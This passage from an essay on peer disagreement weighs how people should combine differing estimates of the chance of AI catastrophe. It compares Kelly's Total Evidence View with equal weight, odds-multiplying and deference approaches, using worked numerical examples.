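Linear averaging has another fault. If someone takes a simple average with each new peer in turn, the result depends on the order in which they meet. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with three peers. Suppose Ruth, at 40%, meets Daniel, at 1%, and then a third person, at 10%. She moves to 20.5% and then to 15.25%. If she meets them in the opposite order, she ends at 13%, and if she meets both at once, at 17%. She can avoid the problem by recording everyone's original estimate and averaging them all each time she meets someone new.

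### What Kelly's view adds

Robins chose his weight by asking how good he is at predicting the future compared with superforecasters. On Kelly's view, that is only part of what matters. Kelly distinguishes a person's general competence from their performance on a particular occasion, and he objects that the Equal Weight View gives a competent person's judgement the same weight whether it is sound or a blunder. The right weight for the superforecasters therefore depends partly on whether the arguments support something like 42%.

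Robins can check this to some extent. In 2025 he wrote that one of his numbers, the 80% chance that all goes well once people have solved superalignment, was based on "nothing but vibes", and he admitted that he lacked the technical knowledge to judge whether anyone could solve it. If he raised the 80% to 95%, and the chance of solving superalignment from 20% to 50%, his impression would fall from 42% to 24%. On Kelly's view, he should move a long way towards other people's estimates when his own reading is this fragile, but less far if he had strong reasons for each number.

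Kelly gives no formula, so his view yields a range of estimates for Ruth and Daniel rather than a single figure. In his example, the reasonable credence lies between what the evidence supports and the midpoint of the two opinions. The table shows this range for their estimates of 40% and 1%. It also shows the result of giving half the weight to what the arguments support and a quarter to each person's opinion, though these weights are illustrative and not Kelly's.

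| | If the arguments support 40% | If the arguments support 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Range, averaging probabilities | 20.5% to 40% | 1% to 20.5% |
| With the illustrative weights | 30.25% | 10.75% |
| Range, averaging log-odds | 7.6% to 40% | 1% to 7.6% |
| With the illustrative weights | 19.0% | 2.8% |

Ruth does not know which column applies to her. If she thinks she and Daniel are equally likely to have read the arguments correctly, she might average 30.25% and 10.75% to get 20.5%, the same figure the Equal Weight View gives. Kelly's view leads her to a different figure only if she can tell, at least to some degree, which of them has the better case.

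### Counting an argument twice

Suppose that an expert's argument has already raised Ruth's estimate from 20% to 40%, and she then learns that the expert's own estimate is 60%. Kelly's 2005 paper contains an argument that she should not raise hers again. An expert listing the reasons to expect catastrophe would give the arguments, but would not add their own belief as a further reason. If Ruth counts the expert's belief as well as the arguments, she seems to be counting the same evidence twice.

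Kelly compares an expert's belief to a driver's age in car insurance. Insurers consider age because teenagers tend to be reckless. But if an insurer knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, the teenager's age would be irrelevant. In the same way, the expert's belief might be irrelevant to someone who has all the evidence behind it.

Even in 2005 Kelly did not think this argument decisive. In a note to his 2010 chapter, he accepts that evidence about the strength of the arguments typically affects what one should conclude from them. This later position seems right, because the insurer knows how the teenager drives, whereas Ruth has only her own fallible judgement of what the arguments support. The expert's 60% is evidence that Ruth has underrated an argument she already knows.

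A standard statistical result relates the two positions. If Ruth's judgement of the arguments and the expert's have independent errors, with variances a and b respectively, the most accurate weighted average gives the expert a weight of a/(a + b). If Ruth made no errors, a would be zero and she could ignore the expert, as the 2005 argument suggests. If they are equally prone to error, the expert's weight is one half. But independence is doubtful because Ruth learned the argument from the expert. If the argument contains a mistake that both have missed, the expert's confidence will not help her find it.

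Robins may also have counted one of the superforecasters' mistakes twice. He gives them less weight partly because they badly underestimated AI's chances at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. But they already knew about that mistake when they gave the 0.88% estimate in 2026, which was higher than their estimates in earlier rounds of the survey. To give them less weight for it again, Robins needs some reason to think that they have not corrected their views enough.

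### Agnosticism below 50%

Kelly claims that evenly balanced opinions push the reasonable credence towards agnosticism, or 50%. This is hard to apply to Ruth and Daniel, whose credences are both below 50%. Agnosticism need not mean a credence of 50%, since someone who knows only that a raffle has 1,000 tickets should give each ticket a 0.1% chance of winning.

A better interpretation follows from Kelly's claim that his view and the Equal Weight View converge when there are enough independent peers, however their opinions are distributed. If thousands of such peers were split evenly between 40% and 1%, the Equal Weight View would give 20.5%, so Kelly's view would have to give about 20.5% too. The push must therefore be towards the average of the opinions, which is .5 in Case 4 only because .8 and .2 are equally far from .5. It remains unclear whether Ruth and Daniel should move towards the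 arithmetic average of 20.5% or the log-odds average of 7.6%.

### Multiplying the odds

Easwaran and colleagues propose a formal rule that does not average at all. If one person gives a proposition a probability of p and another gives it q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others", combines people's credences by multiplying their odds. It is meant as a shortcut for people who cannot carry out a full Bayesian calculation, which would require a prior opinion about every credence a peer might report. Upco gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem if one thinks a peer's chance of reporting a credence of q is proportional to q when the proposition is true and to 1 − q when it is false.

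Upco's main attraction is a property called synergy. In an example from Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident of the right dose of a drug, and an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% confident of the same dose. The doctor ought to become more confident, and Upco gives 99.9%, whereas any average of the two figures is below 97%.

Upco gives strange results when applied directly to p(doom). Ruth's 40% and Daniel's 1% combine to 0.67%, which is lower than either. Robins's 42.22% and the superforecasters' 0.88% combine to 0.64%. This happens because the simple rule treats 50% as neutral, so any estimate below 50% counts as evidence against catastrophe, even if it comes from someone who is very worried.

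Easwaran and colleagues have a remedy for cases like this. Suppose three friends in Southern California know that it is sunny there 80% of the time and have no other information about Saturday. They should all stay at 80%, although multiplying their odds would give 98%. The solution is to make 80% the neutral point, which for two people means dividing the product of their odds by the odds of the default probability. For Ruth and Daniel, everything then depends on the default:

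| Default chance of catastrophe | Ruth and Daniel's combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 40% |
| 5% | 11.3% |
| 10% | 5.7% |
| 40% | 1% |

With a default of 1%, Daniel's estimate adds no new information and Ruth's counts in full. With a default of 40%, the reverse is true. Nobody can settle on a default by looking up how often superintelligence ends in catastrophe, the way friends planning a day at the beach can look up how often it is sunny.

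The rule also assumes that the two people have independent evidence. A later paper, *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), explains that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. Ruth and Daniel have the same evidence, so there is nothing to add. For such cases, Easwaran and colleagues suggest applying the rule to hypotheses about what the shared evidence supports. Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree that the arguments support either 40% or 1%, and each is now only 80% confident in their original reading. Ruth's odds of 4 to 1 in favour of 40% and Daniel's odds of 1 to 4 multiply to even odds, which puts both of them at 20.5%.

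If Ruth were instead completely certain that the arguments support 40%, the same calculation would leave her estimate at 40% and raise Daniel's to match. This would happen even if she had misread the arguments, because the formula includes her confidence but not whether her reading is correct. Kelly would reject that result because he thinks being sure of a misreading doesn't make it reasonable.

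## How the view compares with full deference and with ignoring peers

Ruth could avoid judging her own reading of the arguments by giving it almost no weight. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people should do this in nearly every case. On this view, a person's credence should follow the balance of opinion among their peers and superiors, and their own impression should count for no more than one other peer's. If thirty peers had an average estimate of 5%, including Ruth's 40% would raise the average only to about 6.1%. If the thirty were clearly her superiors on the question, she should adopt their figure.

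Lewis's main argument concerns two people, Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. After they discuss everything they have noticed, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver knows nothing about the tree except their two figures, so he should say 60%. Over 10,000 such trees, he would make smaller errors than someone who always leaned towards Adam or always leaned towards Beatrice. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too. Each has already allowed for the shape of the leaves in their own figure, so averaging does not ignore it, and Adam would count it twice if he then leaned towards his own view.

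Kelly would agree about Oliver but not about Adam, who can look at the leaves again. The 10,000 trees show only that it is a mistake to favour the same person every time. Suppose that, for each tree, either Adam or Beatrice has read the evidence correctly, so that it supports either 80% or 40%, and that each figure is correct equally often. Suppose also that when Adam looks again, he picks out the correct reading three times in four, and that it is sometimes Beatrice's. He should then say 70% when he favours the higher figure and 50% when he favours the lower. His mean squared error would be 0.03, compared with 0.04 for Oliver. But if Adam picks out the correct reading only half the time, he can do no better than Oliver. The comparison therefore depends largely on whether people who disagree can tell, better than chance, which of them is mistaken.

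The evidence on this is discouraging for AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, both groups came to understand each other's arguments but largely kept their own estimates. If two people re-examine the evidence and each still favours their own reading, at most one of them is right, so between them they have done no better than chance. Some individuals may do better, but anyone who claims to needs an answer to the question Lewis puts to people who reject expert opinion, "How are you better?" Showing that the experts are biased is not enough, since the critic may be just as biased and know less.

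Deference has its own difficulty with AI risk, because the experts disagree and it isn't even clear who they are. Lewis's rule of thumb is to find the relevant experts, believe them if they agree, and have little confidence in any answer if they don't. He discusses a similar case, in which someone in the early 1940s asks whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful are on the way. Experts on explosives would probably have said no, and the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The person asking had to understand that the question was really about physics to know which group to believe. Similarly, Ruth cannot choose between superforecasters and AI researchers without some view of what makes AI dangerous, if anything does. Lewis admits that deference is harder and less reliable in such cases, though he thinks it may still work better than studying the subject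 carefully.

### When Kelly sides with deference

In Case 10, two people add ten three-digit numbers in their heads as someone calls them out. They have made about the same number of mistakes in the past. This time one gets 5,863 and the other gets 5,883, and neither remembers the individual numbers. Kelly thinks they should split the difference, even if one of them added correctly, because all they have left is the two answers, and a stranger who was told the answers would have just as much.

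Many people's estimates of p(doom) are probably like these totals. Someone who read the main arguments three years ago may remember concluding 40% but little of why. Until they reread the arguments, they have, on Kelly's reasoning, no more reason to favour that figure than a stranger would. Kelly also thinks it reasonable to treat one's own view and a peer's even-handedly if one has no idea how the peer arrived at theirs, as can happen when a peer gives an estimate without reasons.

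The person who called out the numbers also wrote them down, so the two can go through the sum again. If they still disagreed, Kelly thinks the one whose arithmetic was sound could be relatively confident of her answer. He adds that it is hard to imagine competent people disagreeing about a sum for long. They could easily disagree for years, though, about whether researchers can align a superintelligence.

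### When one may stand firm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading developer of the case that AI could kill everyone, attacked modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. The book is about when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. Yudkowsky argues that people can often tell from a field's incentives where its experts are likely to fail, and he gives examples from central banking and medical treatment. He also suspects that modesty is popular partly because of self-doubt and worries about status, though he thinks people should discuss an idea on its merits before psychoanalysing those who hold it.

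Lewis replies that people with a reputation for being right against the consensus are right more often than chance but still usually wrong, so one should become less sure of a consensus when such a person attacks it, without adopting their view. This seems right as a general policy, but it assumes there is a consensus to fall back on. Looking at incentives does not settle the matter for AI either, because AI companies have commercial reasons to play down the danger and safety researchers are self-selected.

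Yudkowsky does not ignore everyone who disagrees with him. He describes trusting his own judgement when Anna Salamon, who co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, still disagreed after hearing his reasons. He turned out to be wrong. Afterwards he decided to avoid lasting disagreements with her, because she could be right even when his usual rules for deciding whom to trust favoured him. Her disagreement is higher-order evidence in Kelly's sense, though Yudkowsky applies this policy to her and not to peers in general.

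*Against Modesty's Bailey*, a blog post from the same debate, accepts that other people's opinions are evidence. It rejects the stronger claim that nobody may give their own view more weight than other people's unless they can point to information the others lack. Kelly agrees on both points. The post also quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that an "epistemic peer" is someone so impressive that one would defer to them in one's own field without hearing an argument. Kelly's definition is much less demanding, since it requires only that a peer be about as reliable as oneself. By Yudkowsky's definition, hardly anyone has peers, so the Equal Weight View would hardly ever require anyone to revise their opinion.

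Kelly's best example of standing firm is the absurd $450 share of the restaurant bill. But it doesn't clearly favour his view over equal weight. Stewart Cohen, in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, follows other philosophers in pointing out that people know more about their own condition than about anyone else's. A diner can be fairly sure that she herself is sober and sincere. When a friend says something absurd, the likeliest explanation may be that the friend is drunk or joking, and she can discount the answer for that reason. (Cohen calls his view "almost" equal weight because the same knowledge justifies a slight preference for one's own opinion even in ordinary disagreements.)

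Few estimates of p(doom) are absurd in this way. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 10% chance but existential catastrophe by then only a 5% chance has made a plain mistake, because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Neither Daniel's 1% nor Ruth's 40% contradicts anything so certain.

### Two people who both think they are right

Suppose one person puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 95% and another puts it at 0.1%. Kelly's view allows someone who has read the evidence correctly to stay closer to their original estimate, but both will think this applies to them. The Equal Weight View at least gives them an instruction they can both follow, which is to move to about 47.6%.

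Kelly denies that this is a special fault of his view, since on any plausible account of justification people can fall short without noticing. He also denies that good evidence must be able to persuade an opponent. If it had to, nobody would have any evidence when faced with a sceptic who insisted that nothing is evidence for anything. Both replies seem correct as an account of what makes a belief reasonable, but they are much less useful as a method, because the person at 95% and the person at 0.1% can both give them. Kelly advises people in this position to look for new considerations instead of repeating the old ones.

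Adam Elga extends the objection with what Kelly calls a bootstrapping argument. Suppose that whenever Ruth disagrees with a friend who is her peer, she may be 70% confident that the friend is mistaken. After 100 independent disagreements, she could be more than 99.9% sure that the friend had made most of the mistakes. She would have concluded that she was the better judge without checking any of the answers, which is absurd.

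Kelly agrees that it is absurd but says that his view includes no rule of always favouring oneself. How confident Ruth should be depends on the evidence in each dispute, and sometimes she should think that she is the one who is wrong. In his Case 8, someone's positions are better supported than a friend's in the great majority of their disputes, and that person can see this. Kelly thinks that this person may reasonably come to regard themselves as the better judge. Elga's argument therefore refutes a rule of always favouring oneself, but it refutes Kelly's view only if people can never tell that their own reading of the evidence is better.

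Kelly argues that evidence can sometimes justify a belief about what that evidence supports. His example is the belief that the sun is larger than the moon. A person can recognise that their total evidence supports this belief. They can't be relying on further evidence for this, because their total evidence already includes everything they have. So if the arguments really support 1%, Daniel could be better justified than Ruth in trusting his own reading of them.

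Cohen has several answers. One is that Daniel loses this advantage when he meets Ruth. Recognising something means knowing it, and if Daniel still knew that the arguments support 1%, it would be hard to explain why he couldn't simply ignore her. Kelly agrees that he can't ignore her. Another answer is that Daniel needs a reason to think that his reading is better than Ruth's, and he doesn't get one just because he is better justified in trusting his reading than she is in trusting hers. If Daniel's thermometer was serviced yesterday and neither of them knows anything about the condition of Ruth's, he has more reason to trust his than she has to trust hers, but he can't conclude that his is more accurate.

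Cohen also argues that if people could use their own disputed reasoning to downgrade one peer, they could use it to downgrade any number of peers, and even experts. This seems unfair to Kelly, who thinks that the opinions of enough independent peers overwhelm the original evidence. The thermometer argument is stronger. Kelly could reply that Daniel has seen Ruth's reasoning as well as his own, so he has something to compare. Cohen would answer that Ruth has made the same comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. The remaining dispute is whether Daniel may still rely on seeing that an argument is good when a peer says it is bad. Neither philosopher has an argument on this point that the other must accept.

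Cohen is less sure what the person who misread the evidence should do. Suppose the arguments support 1%. Daniel should move to 20.5% because Ruth's opinion is evidence, even though it is misleading. But Ruth's evidence is the arguments and Daniel's opinion, and all of it seems to support 1%. If she moved there, she would end up closer than Daniel to what the arguments support. Cohen suggests that 20.5% could be reasonable for her too. She knows that she generally reasons well, which gives her some reason to trust her original 40% if her mistake was subtle, but not if it was blatant. So Cohen, like Kelly, thinks the quality of someone's reasoning matters, and the two nearly agree about blatant mistakes. They still disagree about subtle ones, which are probably the kind that intelligent people make about AI risk after years of argument.

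### When to stop treating someone as a peer

In 2023 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that estimates of p(doom) below about 20% were very unreasonable. Taken at face value, this criticism applies to most of the people researchers have surveyed. Even the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate below 20%, though for a slightly different outcome.

On Kelly's view, Kokotajlo could be justified in no longer treating such people as peers. But the weakness of her classmate's replies justifies the student in Case 9, whereas a threshold of 20% sorts people only by their conclusions. Someone may give a probability of 5% because they have never thought about the subject, or because they have studied it and expect superintelligence to take a century. Kokotajlo would need to find fault with each person's reasons. He should also become less confident in his own judgement if many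 able people, thinking independently, gave reasons that he considered poor. A sceptic who wants to dismiss everyone above 20% has to meet the same conditions.

Elga's position is in one way more permissive than Kelly's. To keep the Equal Weight View from making people agnostic about every controversial question, Elga says that someone who disagrees with you about enough related matters was never your peer. Two people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about souls and rights, so neither has to give the other equal weight. Kelly objects that this makes the order in which you learn things matter too much. Suppose you first learn of all the moral questions on which you and a friend disagree. You conclude that the friend is not your peer and keep your views. If you had first learned of all the questions on which you agree, you would have accepted the friend as a peer, and later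 disagreements could not have changed that. You would then have to give up your views, even though you would know the same things in the end.

The same thing could happen with AI. The two groups in the 2023 study disagreed about their basic assumptions as well as about p(doom). If that is enough to show that they were not peers, the Equal Weight View did not require either group to change its estimate, and the view would have the least effect where people disagree most. Kelly's view still requires anyone who has misread the arguments to revise their estimate.

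### Different starting points

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the risk far lower. In a dispute like this, both sides may have read the evidence correctly and differ only in their priors, the probabilities they started from. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 50%, and both agree that the evidence is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. After updating correctly, the first ends at 9.2% and the second at 90.9%.

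Kelly rejects the Uniqueness Thesis, so he is inclined to think that two people can sometimes keep different credences and both be reasonable. Cohen also thinks the thesis is probably false, but he denies that its falsity supports Kelly's conclusion. Even if two different credences are equally reasonable, one must be closer to the truth. Someone who admits that a peer's credence is as reasonable as their own, and has no reason to think their own is more accurate, should expect to do better by moving towards the peer's. On this account, people can reasonably hold different credences only while they don't realise that the alternatives are just as reasonable.

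Cohen's argument is persuasive for anyone who wants an accurate estimate. Kelly's own example involves only a slight difference in credence, so it gives little support to the idea that 1% and 50% are both reasonable starting points. People can also argue about priors. Evidence bears on whether to start from the slow pace of most historical change or from the fate of species that met a more intelligent one, and one side may have the better answer.

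### Beliefs, decisions and research

In 2022 the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned how far people should defer to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. He listed several of Yudkowsky's earlier views that he considered dramatic and overconfident. As a young man, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade, and he later seemed too sure that AI would go from modest to overwhelming abilities very quickly. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had originated many of the arguments and had perhaps thought about them longer than anyone else. But he concluded that the poor predictions roughly offset this, so Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers.

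Garfinkel later wrote that he had not done enough to support this conclusion. He had already formed a low opinion of Yudkowsky's record when he chose the examples, he had used the ones that came to mind, and he was no longer sure that one of them belonged on the list. But he still thought the record suggested a bias towards dramatic predictions, and that being the first to take an idea seriously does not make someone the best judge of how likely it is. On Kelly's view, the record bears on Yudkowsky's general reliability but does not settle whether his present arguments are sound. Readers can examine those arguments directly, since he has published them. Garfinkel agreed that people should form their views partly by engaging with arguments and partly by deferring, which is close to Kelly's position.

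Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought that Garfinkel was asking the wrong question. Anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, he argued, and people should care more about whether a thinker has identified the right considerations than about the exact probabilities. He proposed working out which policies each serious worldview recommends and then finding a compromise between them. To show that the probabilities matter less than people think, he imagined a project that is valuable only if Yudkowsky is right about a few central claims. Ngo gives this a 10% chance, and he supposes that Yudkowsky gives it 90%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, and giving the result a weight of 30%, yields

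0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

This only doubles the value of the project, which Ngo thought would rarely change a decision.

A third researcher replied that the differences can be far larger. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction from an engineered disease makes a difference in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it makes a difference in half of them, so the work is worth 5,000 times as much. Ngo's method also requires a weight for each worldview, and cutting one worldview's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources elsewhere. Still, it may be a good way to make decisions, since a foundation could divide its money between two research programmes without agreeing on p(doom). Ngo's method does not compete with Kelly's view, which is about what to believe, but choosing the weights is much the same problem as choosing an estimate.

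A person can also investigate an idea they think is probably wrong. Lewis worries that if everyone deferred, nobody would find new evidence or discover that the experts were wrong. He proposes keeping both an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate. Suppose Ruth's are 40% and 15%. She can spend years on research that only makes sense if her independent impression is right, because the discovery would be valuable even if she is probably mistaken. But she should use 15% when she advises a government on how much to spend on AI safety. Lewis concedes that this may be hard to do in practice, since people who do original work often seem to need more confidence in their ideas than the evidence warrants.
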